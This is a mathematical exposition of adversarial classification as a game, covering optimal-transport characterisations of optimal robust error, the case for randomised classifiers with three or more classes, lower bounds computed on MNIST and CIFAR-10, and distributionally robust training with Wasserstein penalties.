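Each such $S$ yields a classifier. Answer "minus" at every location within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ and "plus" everywhere else. The minus examples in $S$ are then safe, because the attacker can't take them out of the region that answers "minus". A plus example is at risk only if it can reach that region, which puts it within $2\varepsilon$ of $S$. The robust error is therefore at most

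$$\tfrac12\big[1-p_-(S)+p_+(S^{2\varepsilon})\big]$$

As $S$ approaches the supremum in Strassen's theorem, this falls to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$, the lower bound from the pairing.

With the normal classes, the best $S$ is everything up to −0.5. It contains 69.1% of the minus class, and 30.9% of the plus class lies within distance 1 of it, a difference of 0.383. Widening $S$ by 0.5 gives the region up to 0, so the resulting classifier has its threshold at 0.

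If one class is more common, some of its examples are left unpaired. Pydi and Jog extend Strassen's theorem to this case. The attacker picks the part of the larger class that is easiest to pair with the smaller one, and the value of the game is the total mass of one class that can be paired with the other within $2\varepsilon$. This value is at most the mass of the rarer class, because a defender who always predicts the more common label is wrong only on the rarer class.

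*A Notion of Uniqueness* gives an example in which the value reaches that ceiling. On the interval from −1 to 1, the plus class has density $(1-x)/3$ and the minus class has density $(1+x)/6$, so a third of the data is minus. For small budgets, the best classifier predicts "plus" to the left of $(1+\varepsilon)/3$, and its robust error is $\tfrac29(1+\varepsilon)^2$. This error reaches 1/3 at a budget of about 0.22. The attacker can then pair every minus point with a plus point, and the best classifier jumps from a threshold near 0.41 to predicting "plus" everywhere.

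### When a best region exists

The construction from $S$ gets arbitrarily close to the value, but a pure equilibrium needs a region that attains it. In finite-dimensional space, Pydi and Jog prove in Theorem 8 that there is one, along with a worst pair of distributions. They do so through the function

$$v(A)=p_-(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$$

the largest share of the minus class that the attacker can bring into $A$. This is not a probability, because two disjoint regions may both be within reach of the same examples. It does satisfy

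$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B)$$

The inequality holds because an example can reach the union exactly when it can reach $A$ or $B$, and it can reach the intersection only if it can reach both. An example that can reach both may still be unable to reach the intersection, as when $A$ and $B$ are disjoint regions on either side of it. Together with some continuity conditions, the inequality makes $v$ a 2-alternating capacity.

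Peter Huber and Volker Strassen developed a theory of such capacities in 1973 for statistical tests between two hypotheses, each of which allows a set of distributions. If capacities of this kind describe the two sets, there is a best test and a pair of distributions, one from each set, that is as hard to tell apart as the sets themselves. Pydi and Jog show that such capacities describe the infinity-Wasserstein balls around the two classes. The best test is then the defender's region $A^*$, and the hardest pair is the attacker's commitment.

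They state the theorem for Lebesgue-measurable regions, whose robust error can be undefined when the data have no densities, as an earlier example showed. *A Notion of Uniqueness* takes a version for Borel regions from earlier work. This version avoids the problem and still guarantees that both players have an optimal choice.

The freedom to pick any region also gives the defender a best choice in the earlier example, where a tie at the threshold 0 left the defender without one. The defender can include 0 in the region, which makes the robust error exactly 0.

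In more general spaces with the midpoint property, the transport proof still closes the duality gap, but it does not produce a best region. Pydi and Jog say that the capacity argument no longer applies because some expansions are not measurable. Their theorem still guarantees a worst pair of distributions when the classes are equally common, but it guarantees neither that pair nor a best region when they are not. Approximate pure equilibria exist in every case. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium exists, but Pydi and Jog point out that this proof is about a different attacker, who is penalized for moving examples.

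Bhagoji and colleagues claim that a best classifier exists in general spaces. This is not a contradiction, because their theorem assumes that if an open set contains everything within reach of one example, it also contains everything within reach of all sufficiently close examples. Closed balls have this property in finite dimensions but not in infinite dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the standard attacker there.

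### How the best boundary depends on the budget

Two normal classes with equal variances are a special case, because the best threshold stays put as the budget grows. In general, suppose the classifier answers "plus" to the right of $a$, and let $f_-$ and $f_+$ be the class densities multiplied by the class frequencies. Moving $a$ slightly to the right saves minus examples near $a-\varepsilon$ and gives up plus examples near $a+\varepsilon$. At the best threshold the two effects balance:

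$$f_-(a-\varepsilon)=f_+(a+\varepsilon)$$

Without an attacker, we evaluate both densities at $a$ itself. *A Notion of Uniqueness* derives this condition for data with continuous densities on a line, along with its mirror image for boundaries where "plus" lies on the left. The conditions only give us candidates, and we then have to compare their robust errors.

Suppose both classes have mean 0 and are equally common, but the plus class has standard deviation 1 and the minus class has standard deviation 2. The best classifier answers "plus" on an interval around 0. With a budget of 0.5, the formula from *A Notion of Uniqueness* makes this interval much wider than without an attack:

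| Where the classifier answers "plus" | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| between −1.36 and 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.519 |
| between −2.35 and 2.35 | 0.389 | 0.455 |
| everywhere | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each end of the interval moves almost twice as far as the attacker can move an input. The classifier that is best without an attacker has a higher robust error than one that ignores the input. To reach the value of the game, the defender must give up about five percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

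A similar trade-off appears in many dimensions even when the classes have the same shape. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the game for two equally common normal classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix. The best classifier is linear, and the best attack shifts each class towards the other by a constant vector that minimizes the difference between the shifted means relative to the spread of the data.

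For example, let the inputs have 101 independent features with variance 1. The class means are ±1 in one strong feature and ±0.2 in each of 100 weak ones. Without an attack, the weak features together carry more information than the strong one, and the Bayes error is 0.013. Now let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.2. The weak features become useless, because the attacker can shift both class means to 0 in each of them, while the strong feature still separates the classes by ±0.8. The best classifier therefore uses only the strong feature. Its robust error is $\Pr(Z>0.8)=0.212$, and its ordinary error is 0.159. The Bayes classifier, which uses all 101 features, has a robust error of 0.360. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such non-robust features to a mismatch between the attacker's distance measure and the way the data vary.

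The best region need not be unique, and the alternatives can differ in ordinary error. In another example from *A Notion of Uniqueness*, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Three quarters of the inputs to the left of 0 are labelled minus, and three quarters of those to the right are labelled plus. With a budget of 0.2, every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has a robust error of 0.40, which is the value of the game. Their ordinary errors range from 0.25 at the centre to 0.30 at the ends. All of these thresholds belong to equilibria, but only the one at 0 has the lowest possible ordinary error.

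### Averaging over thresholds

Randomizing the classifier can't improve on these results. This follows from the existence of an equilibrium, because an attack that forces an error of at least 0.309 on every region also does so on every mixture of regions. It also follows from the formula in the three-point game. If a mixture answers "plus" at $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its robust error is the average, over levels $t$, of the robust errors of the regions $A_t$ where $p(x) > t$. At least one of these regions does as well as the mixture, and an unrestricted defender can use it.

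The formula still needs a proof. Against a minus example at $x$, the attacker looks for the location within reach where $p$ is highest, and against a plus example for the one where $p$ is lowest. Any number between 0 and 1 equals the length of the set of levels below it, so

$$\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}p(x')=\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{x\in A_t^{\oplus\varepsilon}\}\,dt$$

because the highest value within reach exceeds $t$ exactly when the attacker can get into $A_t$. For a plus example,

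$$\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\big(1-p(x')\big)=\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{x\in(A_t^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\}\,dt$$

Here the attacker can leave $A_t$ if the level $t$ is above the lowest value within reach, but not if it is below. We get the formula by averaging both lines over the data and exchanging the order of integration.

A common way to randomise is to add noise to the input before classifying it. With the two normal classes, suppose the defender adds standard normal noise and then applies the threshold at 0. This amounts to drawing the threshold at random, and every $A_t$ is the region to the right of some threshold. The robust error rises from 0.309 to $\Pr(Z>0.5/\sqrt2)=0.362$, since every threshold other than 0 has a higher robust error.

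When several regions are optimal, the defender can also combine them. By the capacity inequality, applied to both classes, any two regions $A$ and $B$ satisfy

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B)$$

If $A$ and $B$ are both optimal, their union and intersection must therefore be optimal too.

This is consistent with the value of 3/4 in the three-point game, because the defender there had only two classifiers. Every minus point in that data set is within $2\varepsilon$ of every plus point, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the transport formula gives 1/2, the value we found once the constant classifier was available. The proof depends on having two classes. With three, a mixture gives each location several probabilities instead of one, so there is no single level at which to cut.

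### Matching examples in a finite data set

For a data set of $N$ equally likely examples, the transport problem becomes a maximum matching problem. We draw a line between a minus example and a plus example whenever they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A matching is a set of these lines in which no example appears twice. If the largest matching has $m$ lines, the value of the game is $m/N$.

The five-point example from the start has minus examples at −3 and −0.5, plus examples at −2, 0.5 and 2, and a budget of 1. Three pairs are close enough to be joined by a line: −3 with −2, −0.5 with −2, and −0.5 with 0.5. The largest matching has two lines, −3 with −2 and −0.5 with 0.5, so the value is 2/5. Moving each matched pair to its midpoint gives the attack we used earlier to prove this value.

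The best classifier comes from the König–Egerváry theorem about such graphs, which Bhagoji and colleagues say is essentially equivalent to their result in the finite case. By this theorem, the size of the largest matching equals the smallest number of examples that together touch every line. In the five-point example, −2 and 0.5 together touch every line. If the defender gives up on these two, no remaining minus can meet a remaining plus, so a classifier can protect each remaining example by giving its label everywhere within its reach. The threshold at 0.75 does this, with two mistakes out of five.

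Pydi and Jog use the finite case as the first step in proving their extension of Strassen's theorem. They treat the pairing as a linear programme. Its dual has a solution made up of zeros and ones, and the ones identify the set $S$. They then approximate general distributions by finite distributions and pass to the limit.

Standard algorithms find a largest matching in time polynomial in the size of the data set. The exact worst loss of a neural network is usually much harder to find, so the lowest robust error any classifier could have on a data set may be easier to compute than the robust error of one particular network.

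### Lower bounds on images

We can therefore ask how much of the robust error of trained networks is unavoidable. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the transport cost between classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10, for attackers limited in Euclidean distance or in the largest change to any pixel. The best robustly trained networks of the time had errors above the resulting lower bounds, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper reports similar calculations for these three data sets, for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and for augmented versions of the data. They found non-zero lower bounds, so for those budgets no classifier can be completely accurate under attack, even on the images it trained on.

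The gap overstates how far better training could reduce the error. The bound allows the defender to see the whole data set and draw a separate region around every image, but a network has to classify images it has never seen.

A small sample also contains few close pairs, even if the underlying classes overlap heavily. If we draw one minus and one plus from the normal classes above, they lie within 1 of each other with probability 0.223. The sample's value is 1/2 if they do and 0 if they don't, so it averages 0.111, far below the true value of 0.309. The sample's value is never higher on average than the true one, because the classifier that is best for the underlying distribution can't have a lower robust error on the sample than the sample's own best classifier. Images have thousands of dimensions, and two random photographs of different things are rarely near each other, so the sample's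 value may be far too low there.

A positive bound is therefore strong evidence that the budget is too large for the data, but we can infer little about the underlying distribution from a bound of zero. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class's distribution. Applying these bounds to photographs requires knowing or assuming something about how the images of each class are distributed, whereas the matching bound requires only the images.

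## Three classes: why randomness returns

With a third class, even an unrestricted defender may need to randomise. Suppose there is one example of each class, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, each example has probability 1/3, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1.1. The attacker can bring any two examples together at the midpoint of a side, which is 1 away from both. It can't bring all three together, because even the best meeting point, the centre of the triangle, is $2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$ from each corner.

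A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the three examples. To protect the example of class 1, it must output "1" everywhere within 1.1 of that example's corner. That area includes the midpoints of two sides, and the attacker can move each of the other two examples to one of them. The best deterministic robust error is therefore 2/3, which a classifier that always outputs "1" achieves.

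A randomised classifier does better. At any point where an attack can move two examples, it chooses each of their labels with probability 1/2, and at any point where an attack can move only one example, it gives that example's label. Each example is then classified correctly with probability at least 1/2 under any attack, so the robust error is 1/2.

The attacker can also guarantee an error of 1/2 by splitting each example evenly between the two nearest midpoints. Each midpoint then holds two labels in equal amounts, so any answer there is wrong at least half the time. The coin-tossing classifier and this attack form a mixed equilibrium with value 1/2. Like the defender, the attacker needs to randomize, because moving each example to a single location can make only two examples meet, which forces an error of just 1/3.

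García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, published this example for three points with arbitrary probabilities. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, arrived at it independently. If the most common class has probability $w$, the best deterministic robust error is $1-w$. For $w$ of at least 1/2, that is also the value of the game, so the defender needs no coin. For smaller $w$, the value is 1/2, and García Trillos and colleagues prove that no deterministic classifier belongs to an equilibrium. (Dai and colleagues print $\max(p_1,p_2,p_3,\tfrac12)$ as the lowest error in this game, but it is the highest accuracy.)

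The defender gains from randomising only in a narrow range of budgets:

| Budget | Which examples can meet | Best deterministic robust error | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to just under 1.155 | any two, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1.155 or more | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The advantage of randomizing can grow with more classes. Suppose $K$ equally likely classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of the triangle) with side 2. With a budget of 1.1, the attacker can still bring only two examples together at a time. The value stays at 1/2, while the best deterministic robust error is $1-1/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes.

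### Where threshold averaging breaks

With two classes, cutting a mixture at each level of its probability of "plus" gave deterministic classifiers whose average robust error equalled that of the mixture. We can try the same with three. At each location, give every label a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, always in the order 1, 2, 3. A level $t$ then selects one label at each location, and so defines a deterministic classifier. For the coin-tossing classifier, there are two cases:

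| Level | Where 1 and 2 meet | Where 1 and 3 meet | Where 2 and 3 meet | Protected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | answers 1 | answers 1 | answers 2 | 1 |
| above 1/2 | answers 2 | answers 3 | answers 3 | 3 |

Both classifiers have a robust error of 2/3, so their average is also 2/3, while the mixture's is 1/2. The difference comes from class 2. The attacker can move the class 2 example to two places, and the mixture answers "2" at one place when the level is high and at the other when it is low, each half the time. An attacker who knows the level can therefore always fool the classifier on class 2, while one who doesn't succeeds half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this difference in success the matching penny gap. It is 1/2 for class 2 and 0 for the other two classes, so the average gap is 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

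Changing the order of the labels doesn't help. For the average to be 1/2, the length of the levels that protect each class, summed over the three classes, would have to be 3/2. But that sum is at most 1, because each level protects at most one class and the interval has length 1.

### When a finite data set needs randomness

Dai and colleagues turn the game on a finite data set into a linear programme. Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier is right about $v$ under the worst attack. Call a set of examples from different classes a group if the attacker can bring them all to one location. The probabilities of all labels at that location add up to 1, so the $q_v$ of a group can't add up to more than 1. The highest accuracy under attack is therefore at most

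$$\max_{q\ge0}\;\sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every group } e$$

A classifier achieves this maximum if, at each location, it gives each label a probability of at least the largest $q_v$ among the examples of that class that can reach that location. This is possible because the examples that attain these values form a group, so the values add up to at most 1. Any remaining probability can go to any label. The value of the game is 1 minus the maximum.

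In the triangle, the constraints are $q_1+q_2\le1$, $q_1+q_3\le1$ and $q_2+q_3\le1$. Adding them gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le3/2$, so the accuracy is at most 1/2, and setting every $q_v$ to 1/2 achieves this bound. A deterministic classifier must set each $q_v$ to 0 or 1, and at most one can be 1. If the budget lets all three examples meet, the extra constraint $q_1+q_2+q_3\le1$ removes the advantage of randomising.

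With two classes, the programme always has a solution made up of zeros and ones, so a deterministic classifier was enough. The same is true with more classes if the examples can be split into two sets with no meetings inside either set, because the programme then has the same form as with two classes. Such a split exists unless an odd number of examples form a ring in which each can meet the next. On finite data, an unrestricted defender therefore gains from randomising only if there is an odd ring. The smallest odd ring is the triangle. In a ring of five equally likely examples with no other meetings, the best deterministic robust error is 3/5 and the value is 1/2.

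Randomising also makes the defender's optimum easier to compute. Once we have listed the groups, we can solve the linear programme by standard methods. Finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the most probable set of examples in which no two can meet, and Dai and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard for general graphs.

### The attacker's problem as transport among several classes

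García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim treat general distributions and start from the attacker's side. Let $P_i$ be the part of the data with label $i$, and $Q_i$ its attacked version. Once the attacker has committed, the best classifier chooses the class with the most mass at each location. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $Q_i$ everywhere. The attacker wants this mass to be small, so the value of the game is

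$$1-\min_{\lambda,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_K}\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\;Q_i\le\lambda\ \text{ and }\ W_\infty(P_i,Q_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\big\}$$

An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions that minimises the total transport cost to them. García Trillos and colleagues call their version a generalised barycentre because $\lambda$ only has to cover the classes and its mass is part of the cost. In the triangle, the best $\lambda$ puts 1/6 on each midpoint, for a total of 1/2.

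They then divide $\lambda$ according to which classes share each piece of it. For every non-empty set $A$ of classes, let $\pi_A$ be a measure on combinations of inputs, one from each class in $A$, that the attacker can bring together within the budget. The groups that include class $i$ must use up exactly the mass of $P_i$. The value is then

$$1-\min_{\{\pi_A\}}\;\sum_A\pi_A(\mathcal X^A)$$

This is a multi-marginal transport problem, which couples several distributions instead of two. The attacker tries to group all the data so that the groups' total mass is as small as possible, because the defender can be right about only one member of each group. With two classes, each group is a pair or a single example, and the formula gives the mass that can be paired within $2\varepsilon$, as before. For finite data, the problem is the dual of the linear programme of Dai and colleagues.

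Forming the largest possible groups isn't always the attacker's best strategy. Suppose there are six equally likely examples. Three of them can all meet, and each of these three can also meet its own neighbour, which belongs to another class and which no other example can reach. If the attacker brings the three together and leaves their neighbours alone, the defender makes two mistakes out of six, but if the attacker pairs each of the three with its neighbour, the defender makes three.

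In Theorem 2.8, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim state that the duality gap is zero for a wide range of transport costs, including the hard budget. They also show how to build an equilibrium from solutions of the transport problem and its dual. The transport plan gives the attack, and the dual solution gives the defender's probabilities at each location. The construction works only if the resulting classifier is measurable, which the paper guarantees for finite data or continuous costs. The hard budget's cost is discontinuous, so the guarantee covers it only when the data is finite. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) later addressed existence, and Kim and Kwon state that both players always have an optimal choice under conditions that the hard budget meets.

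### Lower bounds for images with many classes

The value is hard to compute for real images because there are so many groups. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so there are about $10^{37}$ combinations to check. Dai and colleagues therefore ignore groups above a certain size. This removes constraints on the defender, so the result is still a lower bound on the robust error. In the triangle with a budget of 1.2, for example, counting only pairs gives 1/2 instead of 2/3.

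García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the loss from this shortcut. If the optimal attack puts mass $m_k$ into groups of $k$ classes, then ignoring groups of more than $L$ lowers the result by at most

$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)m_k$$

In the triangle with a budget of 1.2, the attack uses one group of three with mass 1/3, so the bound is 1/6, exactly the amount lost. They compute the bounds by linear programming or by Sinkhorn's algorithm, which iteratively solves a smoothed version of the transport problem. They test both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper warned that general-purpose solvers may become too slow with more than four classes.

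Dai and colleagues computed bounds for attackers limited in Euclidean distance. One set of experiments used three classes from each dataset, with 1,000 images per class: the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. Considering groups of three images as well as pairs made no difference until the lowest possible error exceeded 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of about 0.6 or more at an attack budget where the lowest possible error was near 0. These were training images, so the network had failed to fit data it had already seen. The gap between the network's error and the lowest possible error was much larger than in earlier work with two classes.

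With all ten classes and the full training sets, larger groups mattered just as little. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, there were about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and none of them changed the bound. Dai and colleagues also compared the optimum with the best models of the time that came with a proof of robustness:

| Data set | Budget | Error of the best certified model | Lowest possible error on the training set |
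|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

As with two classes, a zero in the last column doesn't mean that a classifier could be this robust on new images.

These calculations also limit how much an unrestricted defender could gain by randomising on such data. Dai and colleagues computed an upper bound on the error of the best deterministic classifier, using a procedure that puts the examples in random order and protects each one that comes before every example it can meet. At small budgets, this upper bound almost equalled the lower bound for all classifiers, including randomised ones, so randomising could gain almost nothing. The upper bound rose sharply from a budget of 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and beyond those budgets the two bounds are too far apart to show how much randomising would help.

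The advantage did seem to appear in an artificial data set that resembles the triangle. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three normal distributions in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin. If the means are evenly spaced, an adversary can bring two of them together once its budget reaches about 2.6, and all three once it reaches 3. With a variance of 0.05, a deterministic classifier with three equal sectors matched the optimum up to a budget of 2.5 and did worse above that. Above 2.5, the optimal solution based on pairs alone classified most points correctly with probability close to 1/2. This result is only suggestive, because they compared the optimum with only two deterministic strategies, the three sectors and a constant answer.

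### A small move that halves the value

As with two classes, a tiny change in the data can make the value jump. Kim and Kwon's example has three equally likely classes at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and a budget of 1. They measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, so each pair of points is 2 apart and the origin is exactly 1 from each point. The attacker can move all three examples to the origin, so the value is 2/3.

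If the third point moves to $(-1-\tfrac1n,\,0)$, it is $2+\tfrac1n$ from each of the others and can't meet either. The attacker can then only bring the first two together, and the value drops to 1/3. This holds for every $n$, however close the third point is to its original position.

Kim and Kwon show that such jumps are always upward. When a sequence of data distributions converges weakly, the value at the limit is at least as high as the limit of the values. This is because attacks within the budget can't converge to one that exceeds it, so the attacker never loses options in the limit but may gain some, such as the meeting at the origin.

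The jump in this example affects the value more than it affects the choice of classifier. Kim and Kwon write that any optimal classifier for the original points must give each class probability 1/3 at the origin, but always answering "1" also achieves the optimal robust error of 2/3. Every classifier that is optimal for the moved points is also optimal for the original ones, because its probabilities of being right about classes 1 and 2 on the moved points add up to 1, which already gives the highest possible accuracy on the original points, 1/3. The converse fails because always answering "1" still has a robust error of 2/3 after the move, although 1/3 is now possible.

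More data may therefore not be enough to estimate the value accurately. As a sample grows, its distribution converges weakly to the true one, so the sample's value can't settle above the true value, but weak convergence alone doesn't stop it from settling below. Measurement error can cause the same problem. The computed value is 1/3 if a sensor shifts the third point a millionth to the left, and 2/3 if it shifts the point a millionth to the right.

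One way to check an estimate is to repeat the calculation with slightly different budgets. Let $V_\varepsilon(P)$ be the value at budget $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat P$ be the sample. Suppose we can turn one distribution into the other by moving examples at most $\delta$ without changing their labels, apart from a share $\eta$ of the mass. An attacker can spend $\delta$ of the budget on undoing these moves, so

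$$V_{\varepsilon-\delta}(\hat P)-\eta\;\le\;V_\varepsilon(P)\;\le\;V_{\varepsilon+\delta}(\hat P)+\eta$$

The estimate is reliable if the two outer values are close. In the Euclidean triangle with a budget of 1.1, shifting every point by up to 0.05 doesn't change the value, because it is 1/2 at both 1.05 and 1.15. In Kim and Kwon's example, the value is 0 for every budget below 1 and 2/3 at 1, so even a tiny $\delta$ leaves the value at 1 uncertain. A new photograph is usually far from every image in the sample, so for photographs $\delta$ may have to be larger than the budget, and the inequality then barely constrains the value.

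## Attackers limited on average or by a penalty

In the games so far, each example had its own limit on how far the attacker could move it. Much of the work on distributional robustness instead limits the average movement over the whole data set, or sets no limit and penalizes movement.

Suppose a classifier is right about 100 equally likely examples, all at distance 1 from its decision boundary. An attacker who may move each example by at most 0.1 can't cause any mistakes. If only the average movement has to be at most 0.1, the attacker can move ten examples by 1 and leave the other 90 alone, for an error of 10%.

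Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that an attacker with an average budget faces a knapsack problem. Let example $i$ have probability $p_i$ and distance $d_i$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker chooses how much mass $v_i$ to move from each example:

$$\max_v\;\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le p_i,\quad \sum_i d_i v_i\le\varepsilon$$

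The best plan moves the nearest examples first and continues until the budget runs out. Examples that are already misclassified use none of the budget. The last example may have to be split. With an average budget of 0.105, the attacker of the 100 points moves ten and a half of them, while an attacker who can't split a point can move only ten. Under a hard cap, an attacker replying to a fixed classifier never needs to split an example.

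The best classifier also depends on which attacker the defender faces. Suppose a minus at −1 and a plus at 1 are equally likely, and the budget is 0.2. Under a hard cap, every threshold from −0.8 to 0.8 has essentially no robust error, so the defender has no reason to prefer one. Under an average cap, the threshold at 0 has an error of 0.2/1 = 0.2, while the threshold at 0.5 has an error of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the plus is only 0.5 away. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for small enough average budgets on finite data, the best classifier is always a maximum-margin classifier, like the threshold at 0. Among the classifiers with the fewest ordinary mistakes, it keeps the nearest correctly classified example as far from the boundary as possible.

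### A larger ball and an upper bound

The usual $p$-Wasserstein distance averages the $p$-th power of the movement:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Let $\mathcal{B}_{p,\varepsilon}(P)$ be the set of distributions that an attacker can produce from $P$ with fixed labels and a $p$-th power average of at most $\varepsilon^p$. If no example moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average of $d^p$ can't exceed $\varepsilon^p$. So $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is contained in $\mathcal{B}_{p,\varepsilon}(P)$, and

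$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_{p,\varepsilon}(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the robust risk, and it can be loose. For the 100 points, the attacker can move a share $0.1^p$ of the mass, which is 10% for $p=1$, 1% for $p=2$ and 0.1% for $p=3$. As $p$ grows, the share tends to zero, which is its value under a hard cap.

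The difference is much larger for the two normal classes with means −1 and 1. Here is the error of the threshold at 0 when all three attackers have a budget of 0.5:

| What the budget limits | Error of the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|
| the movement of every example | 0.309 |
| the root mean square movement ($p=2$) | 0.597 |
| the average movement ($p=1$) | 0.741 |

The first attacker uses some of its budget on examples it can't push over the boundary, while the third uses that budget to move other examples by up to 1.65. A classifier that ignores the input has an error of 0.5 against all three attackers, which is worse than the threshold's error under the hard cap but better under the other two limits. A defender who minimises the upper bound may therefore choose the wrong classifier for the original problem.

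The minimax theorem for randomised classifiers still holds when the attacker chooses from $\mathcal{B}_{p,\varepsilon}(P)$. This set is convex because mixing two plans also mixes their average costs. It is weakly compact in finite dimensions because an attacker with an average budget of $\varepsilon$ can move at most a share $\varepsilon/r$ of the mass further than $r$, and because a limit of plans within the budget is also within the budget. If the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous, the proof given for the three-point game applies unchanged.

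All examples and classes now share one budget, so we can no longer treat each example independently by taking a supremum for it inside the expectation.

### Charging for movement

A price on movement makes the examples independent again. Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $x'$, and let $C(P,Q)$ be the lowest expected cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ without changing labels. If the attacker pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, then

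$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\lambda\,C(P,Q)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\varphi_\lambda(x,y)\big],\qquad \varphi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{g(x',y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big\}$$

The reason is that choosing $Q$ and then the minimum-cost coupling amounts to choosing any coupling whose first marginal is $P$. The attacker's payoff is the average of $g(x',y)-\lambda c(x,x')$ over this coupling. No constraint links the examples, so the attacker can maximise this expression separately for each one. If the cost is zero within distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, $\varphi_\lambda$ is the largest loss within that distance for every positive $\lambda$, which recovers the identity for robust risk.

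The penalised form also solves the problem with an average cap. For a budget $\rho$ on the expected cost,

$$\sup_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]\big\}$$

One direction follows from the definition of $\varphi_\lambda$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]+\lambda\rho$ for every $Q$ within the budget and every $\lambda\ge 0$. The other direction needs a duality theorem. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) takes this theorem from earlier work and also proves it for convex, continuous costs.

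For the 100 points, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, a successful attack gains 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so $\varphi_\lambda=\max(0,1-\lambda)$. The right-hand side is then the minimum of $0.1\lambda+\max(0,1-\lambda)$, which is 0.1 at $\lambda=1$. The attacker moves all 100 points if $\lambda<1$ and none if $\lambda>1$. Moving ten points is a best response only at $\lambda=1$, where the attacker is indifferent. Setting a penalty is therefore not equivalent to setting a budget, and a defender who fixes the penalty learns only afterwards how much movement it led to.

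### Training against the penalised attacker

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty weight $\lambda$ and train a network to minimise the average of $\varphi_\lambda$. Their method is ordinary adversarial training with a different attack step, which uses gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for moving the example. The attack doesn't have to project the input back into a ball, because the penalty keeps it near its starting point.

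The penalty can also make the attacker's problem easy to solve if the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times half the squared distance from the original input. Subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature in every direction by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $L$, the penalized loss is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly.

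Take the loss $1-\cos x$ on a line, for which $L=1$, and an example at 0. With a penalty weight of 2, the penalized loss has its only peak at 0, so the attacker leaves the example there. With a weight of 0.1, the highest peaks are at about −2.85 and 2.85, and 0 is a local minimum between them. The slope at 0 is zero, so a gradient search that starts from the example never moves and misses both peaks.

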